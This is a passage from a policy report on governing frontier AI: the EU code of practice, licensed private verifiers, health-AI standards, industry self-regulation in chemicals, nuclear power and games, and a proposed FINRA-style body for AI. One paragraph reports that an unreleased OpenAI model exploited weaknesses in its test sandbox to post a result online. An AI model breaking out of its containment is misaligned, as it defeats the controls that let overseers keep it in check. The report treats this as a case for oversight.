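The EU uses a different method for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Commission appointed independent experts to write a voluntary code of practice, which it published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The Commission could enforce the underlying legal duties from 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported.

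A company that signs the code can show compliance in a way the regulator already accepts. Signing doesn't create a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards can create. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way and can expect more requests for information.

One of the code's commitments covers who inside a company is responsible for severe risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles, which are overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A developer might have its head of research own the risk that a model helps with cyberattacks, and have an internal auditor check the safeguards. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission published a report on how to interpret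 this one commitment, which suggests that signatories could reasonably disagree about what they had promised.

The drafting was more open than JTC 21's in some respects. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and the Commission named the chairs. But model developers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl later concluded in a report that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*.

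### Licensed private verifiers

In the EU, private experts write the standards and public authorities enforce the law. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, would have given private organisations a larger role. In the bill's original form, the state's attorney general would have licensed "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to set safety requirements for AI models and applications, certify the ones that met them and monitor them afterwards. If a certified product injured someone, its developer would have had a defence against a civil lawsuit.

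Supporters hoped that specialist organisations could update their rules faster than a legislature could, and that the state would only have to supervise a few licence holders. Developers would volunteer because of the legal protection.

The danger was that developers could choose their verifier. If one verifier required six months of testing and another required two weeks, both certificates might offer the same protection in court, and the second verifier would probably get more customers. Credit-rating agencies have the same problem, but here an injured person could also lose compensation. The attorney general could have revoked a lax verifier's licence, but would have needed enough technical staff to tell that it was lax.

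SB 813 stalled in California's Senate Appropriations Committee in 2025. That year, the state instead enacted SB 53, which has no licensed verifiers. Two proposals in Congress, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would also use independent verification organisations. A federal licence would stop developers from looking for the most lenient state, but they could still look for the most lenient verifier.

### Advising governments and coordinating guidance

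Standards bodies also work with governments without gaining legal power. On 18 May 2026, eight groups launched Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination (MOSAIC) to reduce confusion caused by competing security guides. Its charter members include the Coalition for Secure AI, the Cloud Security Alliance, two OWASP projects and NIST. The Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) says MOSAIC's first outputs would simplify terminology and align existing guidance.

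Common definitions would help the bank. If two guides use "prompt injection" for different attacks, a supplier can truthfully claim to be protected against one and leave the bank exposed to the other. NIST cannot fine anyone, but companies and other agencies widely use its frameworks, and the Texas safe harbour names one of them. A definition that MOSAIC's members agree on could therefore end up in a statute through NIST. That would be useful, but it is also a reason to find out who took part in the working groups.

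Governments can also connect their tests to those of other countries. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's IMDA published a comparison of NIST's risk framework with Singapore's AI Verify tests. A company that had used those tests could see which parts of NIST's framework they covered and avoid repeating the work.

The British government has focused on the people who check AI systems. In June 2026 it launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) describes its purpose as building trust in AI and helping the economy grow through responsible adoption. Those aims may conflict when a good auditor finds that a company should not adopt a product. The government had planned for such a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assurance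 providers. Almost anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, so a shared measure of competence would help buyers even before any law required an audit.

The Partnership on AI has taken on a diplomatic role. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and the Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, co-led the discussions on safety and security with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, 2026), they call for independent testing of new systems before release and for developers to publish their safety protocols. They also want the UN to build a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the OECD's principles and the standards of ISO and NIST.

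Finlay's role gives the Partnership, a private charity, unusual access to a forum of governments. A minister shared the role, and neither could bind any of the 170 countries that attended. But about half of the Partnership's income comes from companies that a common baseline would affect. Finlay and the minister propose a trust fund to help poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups attend, which would make it easier for others to challenge the Partnership's view.

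### The Coalition for Health AI

Close ties with government can also damage a standards body. Hospitals, universities and technology companies formed the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in 2021 to write guidance for AI in medicine. Its members include the Mayo Clinic, Duke, Stanford, Microsoft and Google.

In December 2023 several of CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of laboratories to test health AI. Two federal officials co-wrote the proposal, one from the Food and Drug Administration and one from the government's health technology office. Both had non-voting roles with CHAI, which they later gave up. The laboratories would have helped hospitals with no data scientists, because a model that predicts sepsis well at Stanford may do badly on another hospital's patients. But some of the likely laboratories belonged to institutions that develop medical AI. Republican members of Congress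 objected in 2024 that large organisations could end up judging their smaller competitors' products.

CHAI then partnered with the Joint Commission, a private non-profit that accredits hospitals and has more direct influence over them. The US government generally accepts the Commission's accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets the conditions for treating Medicare patients. The two organisations announced the partnership in June 2025 and published their first guidance that September. It recommends, among other things, that hospitals set up a governance structure for AI, monitor tools after buying them, check for bias and report safety problems confidentially. They planned to follow it with more detailed playbooks and then a voluntary certification.

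The guidance CHAI helped write is not a condition of accreditation, but a hospital manager might follow it as if it were, because the Joint Commission both recommends it and sends the inspectors. If the Joint Commission later made it a condition, the guidance could affect a hospital's Medicare income without any vote in Congress.

In October 2025, officials at the Department of Health and Human Services publicly attacked CHAI. Jim O'Neill, then the deputy secretary, told Politico that the coalition did not speak for the department. The officials saw CHAI as an attempt by big companies and health systems to set rules that start-ups would have to follow.

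Their criticism had some basis, given who belonged to CHAI and who might have run the laboratories. But the administration also wanted fewer restrictions on AI, which gave it a policy reason to oppose the coalition whoever sat on its board. Small hospitals still need guidance on how to check a product, and if neither the government nor an independent body provides it, they will probably rely on the seller.

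CHAI was vulnerable because its authority had come partly from officials whom an election could replace. Such a body might do better to publish its conflicts of interest and test results, which would still be useful under a government that disliked it. The department also had more power than a critical interview suggests, since federal officials approve the Joint Commission's role in Medicare and could object if the AI guidance became compulsory.

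### Do private standards prepare the ground for law or delay it?

Legislators can build on private standards. California could require platforms to preserve provenance data because engineers had already designed a way to record it. EN 18286 reuses the parts of ISO/IEC 42001 that fitted European law. Writing these texts from scratch would have taken longer, and lawmakers might have chosen a technology that didn't work.

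Voluntary practice can also show that a rule is feasible. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen notes that Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and letting them publish their findings with limited redactions. If this works, other developers will find it harder to argue that such access is impossible. Nguyen still wants Congress to back the evaluators with law.

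The case that standards delay law is strongest in Europe, where lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules largely because the standards were late. A person denied a loan by a biased system in early 2027 will lack protections that were due in August 2026. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies had deliberately slowed the standards committee, JTC 21. The Observatory did not prove this, and the difficulty of the committee's work is enough to explain much of the delay. Companies had also lobbied for more time for their own reasons.

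Europe's experience is a better argument against making a law wait for standards than against private standards in general. The Commission first proposed making the new start dates depend on whether standards were available, with a final deadline, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate, although the Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so. If companies believed it would use that power, they would have less to gain from a slow standards committee.

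Some questions should not go to a standards committee. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that neither the AI Act nor its technical standards were likely to answer the hard legal and political questions that the Act raises. For example, engineers can measure how much more often a lending model rejects women than men with the same income, but how large a gap the law should tolerate is a political decision. A committee that can't agree on a limit may only require companies to document the gap.

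If private standards bodies never finished their work, California's SB 53 would still require developers to publish their frameworks, and the state could still enforce them. The Texas safe harbour could continue with NIST's framework alone. The EU's high-risk duties will now start on fixed dates, but without a cited standard, companies would have to work out for themselves what the authorities expect, which would be hardest for small companies.

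## Has industry self-regulation reduced harm in other industries?

American chemical companies, nuclear power operators and video game publishers set up programmes to police themselves after pressure from the public or Congress. Chemical plants in the industry's programme did not cut pollution faster than other plants, though they may have had fewer accidents. The safety record of nuclear plants improved a great deal, but nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the industry's own inspectors. Shops became far less willing to sell violent games to children.

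A decline in harm after a programme begins might have happened anyway, so the best studies compare firms that joined with firms that did not. But firms choose whether to join, and those that do may already have been cleaner, dirtier or under closer scrutiny than the rest.

### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade association, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme it required all its members to adopt.

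The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets. Companies had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each decided by how much, and using less office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

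In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

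The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. But members started out dirtier than comparable firms and improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside pressure onto non-members.

This comparison would be unfair if companies joined because their pollution was unusually hard to reduce. King and Lenox therefore also used a fixed-effects model, which in effect compares each firm with itself before and after it joins or leaves. In that model, the difference between members and non-members was not statistically significant. But few firms joined or left during the study, so there was little data for estimating the effect of membership this way.

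Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with the problem differently. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables, factors that affect whether a firm joins but do not directly affect a given plant's pollution. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. That pressure would not by itself make the Louisiana plant cleaner, so a change there would probably be due to the programme.

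The study found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Members' emissions may still have fallen, because the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, but the gap equals almost four years of those cuts. The method would fail if, for example, a cleaner process that Dow developed for New Jersey spread to Louisiana. But that would make the programme look better than it was, so it can't explain the poor result.

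King and Lenox suggest that members may do worse because a common programme can act as a "smoke screen" that makes all members look alike, so campaigners and regulators find it harder to single out the worst ones. A dirty company could join for this protection and then make less effort.

#### Accidents and outside audits

The same two economists found better results for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100, or about 15% on the same baseline. The size of the programme's effect is therefore very uncertain, but even the smaller reduction would have saved an estimated $180 million a year.

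Companies probably had more reason of their own to prevent accidents than to cut emissions. An explosion can destroy a company's plant and injure its staff, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. Companies would therefore have reason to follow other members' advice on avoiding explosions even if nobody checked whether they did.

From 2005 the association required independent auditors to certify every member, with renewal every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014), a study of 1,460 facilities, found no significant effect on accidents. The earlier accident study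 estimated the effect of membership as a whole, while the 2014 study estimated only what certification added, so the two results are compatible.

The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, not whether its emissions were low. A company could pass with modest goals and good paperwork. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also covers management systems, so it may be weak evidence of how much harm a company's AI causes.

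### Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission had urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". All American operators of commercial nuclear plants belong to INPO. Its board consists of its own chief executive and chief executives of member companies, and outsiders sit only on an advisory council. The Frontier Model Forum's board is similar, but INPO has far more power over its members, and its budget of about $110 million is more than 30 times the Forum's revenue.

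The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in a chapter of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. For the largest reviews, 18 to 25 experts examine areas such as maintenance, training and radiation protection, and watch operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO gives the plant a confidential score from 1 to 5 and tells the company's chief executive the results in person.

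Many of the inspectors are on loan from other utilities, and INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. They know how a plant works and can take good ideas back to their own plants. They may also be lenient with a plant whose staff could inspect theirs next year, although the INPO employees on each team should limit this.

Chief executives must attend a meeting about the evaluations, and those whose plants perform poorly must answer for them, according to Claims Journal (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the magazine that he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear reactors in Michigan but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio.

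INPO also sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities sponsor, and poor results raise a company's premiums. If a company still does not fix its problems, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and eventually suspend the company's membership.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine or close a plant. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". If INPO finds a violation of federal rules, it must make sure the NRC is informed. King and Lenox write that INPO also twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

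Confidentiality encourages staff to admit mistakes, but it also keeps information from the public. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the NRC had decided about 12 times in two years not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. Other plants learned of the problems, but people living near those plants might not have. The auditors found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections at that time, although the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection in the early 1980s because INPO was doing similar work.

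#### How much credit does INPO deserve?

INPO reports that the typical American plant could supply more than 93% of its maximum output at the end of 2024, and that radiation doses and industrial accidents were near record lows. But emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO says its goal of halving the number of serious events from the 2021 level is "proving to be challenging". These figures come from INPO itself, though people outside the industry can see that there has been no American accident comparable to Three Mile Island since INPO was founded.

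Since every operator belongs to INPO, researchers have no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where nearly all firms adopt a programme at the same time. A 1998 MIT study modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns, but any such result depends on an assumption about what would have happened without INPO.

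Several other things could have made plants safer. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's trade association, also credits the utilities' safety culture, a strong regulator and the NRC's focus on the most important risks. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, says the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit. Utilities also have a financial reason to run plants safely, since Place says even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

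INPO may be about to lose some of its advantages. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. The NRC also plans fewer inspections, which its chair has justified partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The industry built that culture while the NRC was inspecting it closely, so the culture might not last if the NRC inspects less.

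### Video games: the Entertainment Software Rating Board

The games industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994, when Congress was considering regulating violent games. The board rates games M, for "Mature", if they are suitable for people aged 17 and over. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, tested whether shops respected this rating by sending children aged 13 to 16 to buy M-rated games without a parent.

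| Survey | Children able to buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005 | 42% |
| 2007 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

The 2007 and 2008 figures come from Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*, and the rest from the FTC's own reports. The surveys did not all cover the same kinds of shop. In the FTC's 2005 survey of 406 stores, children's attempts to buy succeeded 63% of the time at local and regional sellers but only 35% at national ones. The 2012 survey covered only national and regional chains, so a small part of the decline may reflect the choice of shops. The early improvement coincided with a rise in the share of staff who asked the child's age, from 15% in 2000 to 50% in 2005.

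Shops enforced game ratings better than ratings for other entertainment. The FTC found that in 2012, children who tried to buy R-rated cinema tickets succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 30% for R-rated DVDs and 47% for music CDs with an explicit-content warning. Target refused to sell an M-rated game in all 37 attempts but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of the children who tried to buy them, so it was not equally strict about all age-rated products.

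The ESRB's checks may help explain the difference. Most large games retailers belonged to its retail council, whose members faced two undercover audits a year, according to a report to Congress by the FTC (2009). Politicians were also paying particular attention to games. GameSpot's *FTC: M-rated sales to minors down* noted that shops faced no penalty in 2006 for selling M-rated games to children, but the Los Angeles Times' *Survey: Fewer Kids Able to Buy Mature Games* reported that many state and federal lawmakers wanted to ban such sales. A 2008 bill in the House of Representatives would have introduced fines of $5,000, according to Kotaku.

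That threat largely disappeared in June 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors because it violated free speech. The following spring, shops still turned away 87% of the children. The improvement thus continued after a law had become unlikely, perhaps because checking ages had become routine.

The surveys measured sales rather than harm. Researchers disagree about whether violent games hurt children, and a child who couldn't buy a game could still play it at a friend's house. The 2012 survey also left out downloaded games. The rule was unusually easy to follow and to check, since a shop lost one sale by obeying it and the FTC could test it by sending a teenager to try to buy a game.

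### Five conditions for self-regulation

King and Lenox concluded that an industry programme may need sanctions imposed by "informed outsiders". King adds in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and evaluate their members impartially. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. This gives companies a reason to care about one another's behaviour, but it also lets some of them leave the work to others.

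The table uses these ideas to compare the three industries with AI developers.

| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Video games | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Weak | Strong | Weak for shops | Weak in private bodies, stronger in some laws |
| Outside inspection | None required until 2005, then audits of management systems | Regular, by peers and the government | Regular undercover tests | Limited, and mostly with the developer's permission |
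| Measurable harm | Yes, for emissions and accidents | Partly, through shutdowns and radiation doses | Sales, but not effects on children | Only for some harms |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Credible threat of law | Yes | Yes, with a regulator already in place | Yes, until 2011 | Yes, but it varies by place |

Chemical companies had measurable emissions, a shared reputation and good reason to fear new laws. These conditions were evidently not enough, because members of the industry's self-regulation program did not cut pollution faster than non-members. Adding outside audits in 2005 made no detectable difference, which suggests that what auditors measure matters as much as whether they are independent. Games retailers, however, improved without legal penalties, so strong sanctions may not be necessary when a rule is cheap to follow and easy to check.

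#### Which conditions hold for AI?

Of these conditions, the threat of law is the one AI developers most clearly face. California and the European Union already have laws covering the most capable models, and Congress has three proposals for a federal regulator. The threat is weaker where politicians keep changing their plans, as the EU did when it postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

The private AI bodies mostly lack sanctions. The Frontier Model Forum has no published power to fine a member, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not decided what enforcement powers their planned authority will have. California can fine a developer for breaking the developer's own safety framework, but the state does not enforce a private inspector's findings. A developer that ignored the Forum would have less to fear than a utility that ignored INPO.

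Independent researchers test some AI models, though usually on terms the developer sets. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators employee-level access, which would be a big step towards INPO's system if they keep the promise. But no private body visits every leading developer on a schedule and scores each one.

Measuring harm is even harder. Outsiders can count unlabelled AI images or test how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory that would give comparable figures for every company each year. Like AI, nuclear power carries a risk of disasters too rare to count, so nuclear operators track equipment failures and emergency shutdowns as warning signs. The Open Secure AI Alliance's proposal to collect reports of near misses could eventually provide similar warning signs for AI security.

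AI developers share a reputation to some extent, since a disaster caused by one company's model could lead to restrictions on all of them. But they also compete for customers, and one company may gain sales when another is embarrassed. Rees noted that regulation had limited competition between nuclear utilities, which made it easier for them to cooperate. A shared reputation can also encourage the wrong response, since, as King and Lenox observe, a trade association can protect its members by changing public opinion of them without reducing the harm.

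#### Limits of the comparison

These analogies can't show what a self-regulatory body for AI would achieve. Three industries are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, and other industries might have suggested different conditions. The outcomes also differ, so evidence about refused sales in games shops is little help in working out how to prevent a catastrophe.

The technology differs too. INPO built its standards over decades around large, conventional reactors, and it is now struggling to recruit companies with new designs. AI developers release new models every few months, so an inspection could be out of date before the next visit. Thieves could also copy a model and run it somewhere else, which they could not do with a reactor. But AI has only a handful of leading developers, compared with about 160 chemical firms in Responsible Care in 1996, so they should be easier to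 monitor.

If the chemical industry is any guide, AI developers will cooperate best on problems that hurt them directly, such as model theft or attacks on their servers. The emissions studies give less reason to expect voluntary progress on harms that fall mainly on other people, such as discrimination by lending models or the use of AI to help make weapons.

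## How would a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI be governed?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokerage firms. Their reported plan leaves out the federal supervision and compulsory membership that give FINRA its power. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who publicly proposed the idea in July 2026, had asked for government oversight and, eventually, compulsory testing.

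### How FINRA works

FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It is a private non-profit with revenue of more than $1 billion a year, most of it from member firms. These firms pay annual charges based on their revenue and staff numbers, a small fee on trades, and fees for services such as registering brokers. FINRA keeps the fines it collects, but its policy is not to spend them on staff pay or routine costs, so that inspectors don't gain financially from imposing them.

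Industry has ten seats on FINRA's board. Small firms elect three governors, mid-sized firms elect one and large firms elect three. The board appoints the other three from particular lines of business. Under FINRA's bylaws, public governors must outnumber industry governors, and a public governor may not have a material business relationship with a broker or dealer. But industry governors help choose the public governors, because the board itself appoints them from names that its nominating committee recommends.

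The public majority grew out of a scandal on Nasdaq, a market NASD then owned. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, which cost investors money and suggested that the dealers were colluding. After an investigation, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) criticised NASD in 1996 for failing to police dealers who had too much influence over it. NASD agreed in a settlement to fill at least half its board with people from outside the industry.

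FINRA must file each proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Some changes, including many to fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

FINRA can demand records and testimony from any member and, if people refuse, bar them from the industry. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within the organisation, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC can cancel or reduce a penalty it considers excessive but can't increase one, so its review does more to protect firms from harsh penalties than to protect investors from lenient ones.

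### FINRA's record

Many of FINRA's critics think it is too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), an article in Fortune, collects several of their complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay occasional fines of several million dollars than to comply with the rules. FINRA's largest fine at the time, $57 million against the trading app Robinhood in 2021, was about 3% of Robinhood's revenue that year.

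FINRA can also label a risky firm "restricted". According to Kahn, SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA did not apply the label to any firm in the first year it had this power, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. SLCG works for lawyers who sue brokers, so it has a reason to look for failures. A new rule may also take more than a year to produce results. But SLCG based its analysis on public information about complaints, regulatory actions and brokers' previous employers, which FINRA could have checked too.

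In a 2019 study, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined the disciplinary records of American financial advisers. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. The study doesn't show how much misconduct there would have been without FINRA. It was possible only because FINRA publishes brokers' records, and nobody publishes anything similar about AI developers.

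### How much power can a private body have?

Alpine Securities, a small brokerage firm in Utah, has argued in court that FINRA's power over it is unconstitutional. In 2022 a FINRA hearing panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money, partly by replacing a $100 annual fee with one of $5,000 a month. The panel ordered Alpine's expulsion, and Alpine appealed within FINRA. The following year FINRA accused Alpine of continuing the same practices and started a faster case to expel it. Alpine then sued.

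Alpine relied partly on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress can let a private organisation help enforce federal law only if a government agency stays in control. Expulsion in the faster case would have taken effect before the SEC could review it, and a brokerage firm that can't trade may not survive long enough to win an appeal. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled by two votes to one that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for requesting a review had passed. The court let FINRA continue the case, though one judge would have stopped the whole proceeding. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

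The ruling was preliminary and narrow, and it left most of FINRA's powers intact. Later that June, the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates the charges and a federal agency approves them. Private bodies can evidently do much regulatory work as long as a government agency makes the final decision.

An AI self-regulator with legal power to keep a model off the American market would probably face a lawsuit like the one Alpine Securities brought against FINRA. A small developer with one product could run out of money while waiting for an appeal, so a court might require a federal agency to confirm a refusal before it took effect. The agency would need staff who could judge a disputed test for biological risks within days. Congress could allow temporary emergency blocks followed by a quick review, but courts have not decided whether that would be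 enough.

A purely private body avoids this constitutional problem because it does not use government power. It can expel a developer, but the developer can still sell its models.

### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis proposed that the United States establish a standards body for frontier AI, structured as a partnership or self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would have to pay for scarce experts and large amounts of computing power.

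The body would decide which models count as frontier by setting thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and would raise the thresholds as AI improved. It would test those models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other fields, working with federal agencies and national laboratories where national security was involved. It would also look for signs that an AI agent deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write secret tests, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

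At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This rule would cover foreign models and models whose weights anyone can download. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

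The essay proposes a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, but doesn't give them a majority or explain who would choose them. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he wanted most of the board to be independent, with winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, among its members. Industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats. Hassabis hoped the body would be working by the end of 2026.

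Thirty days is an upper limit in the voluntary stage, so a developer could hand over a model two days before launch and still say it had taken part. If a company launched a new model every three months and each review took the full 30 days, it would have a finished model waiting for about a third of the year. This would give companies that release often a strong reason to press for shorter tests.

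Testing before release also comes too late for some dangers. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was instructed to post a result on GitHub while running in a sandbox, a test environment meant to block access to the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox so that it could post the result. OpenAI paused deployment of the model and developed new safeguards. A review in the month before release might have found this behaviour, but only after the model had broken out of the sandbox.

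### Amodei's alternative

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a government agency, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration, the body that certifies aircraft and can ground them. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, Amodei's agency could block dangerous models from the start, while Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred a US-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify companies and countries, and those that didn't comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

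An agency like the FAA would not depend on AI companies' willingness to pay or to hand over their models, but it might still depend on their engineers if it couldn't hire enough specialists. The FAA has long let aircraft makers' employees do some certification work on its behalf, and Boeing employees did part of this work on the 737 MAX. After two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Congress tightened the rules on delegation.

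It would also depend on politicians. In July 2026 the head of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works on testing frontier models, resigned after about three months. Kahn reports that the Trump administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In September, Stavros Gadinis argued in Fortune that AI companies needed independent standards and audits, and that a regulator controlled by the White House was the wrong answer (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). A self-regulator with its own income would be better protected from a president who wanted to punish one developer or help another, although the agency supervising it might not be.

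### From federal oversight to a private plan

The government was already deciding case by case which models companies could release. In June 2026 it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then agreed to release GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted before releasing it to the public. Hassabis told Axios that the episode had been "a bit of a wake-up call". Developers had an interest in a process with published rules and a deadline.

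Three days after Hassabis's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body, which the SEC would supervise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal. The SEC's authority over self-regulators covers the securities industry, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before the SEC could approve biological tests or order an AI company to join. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission also supervises a self-regulator, the National Futures Association, although Kahn calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit power to oversee such bodies.

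On 4 August the White House met the leading developers and agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. According to Fortune (2026), the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so the public could not see which models it covered. A draft executive order on a federally supervised standards body failed to win enough support inside the administration.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before Amodei publicly called in September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 24 September, The Information reported that the three were going ahead with the Standards Authority for Frontier AI without the government and hoped to launch it around the turn of the year.

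Stan adds that the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. By early December 2026, the authority had apparently not launched, and the three companies did not appear to have announced a charter, board or chief executive.

#### The Joint Commitment

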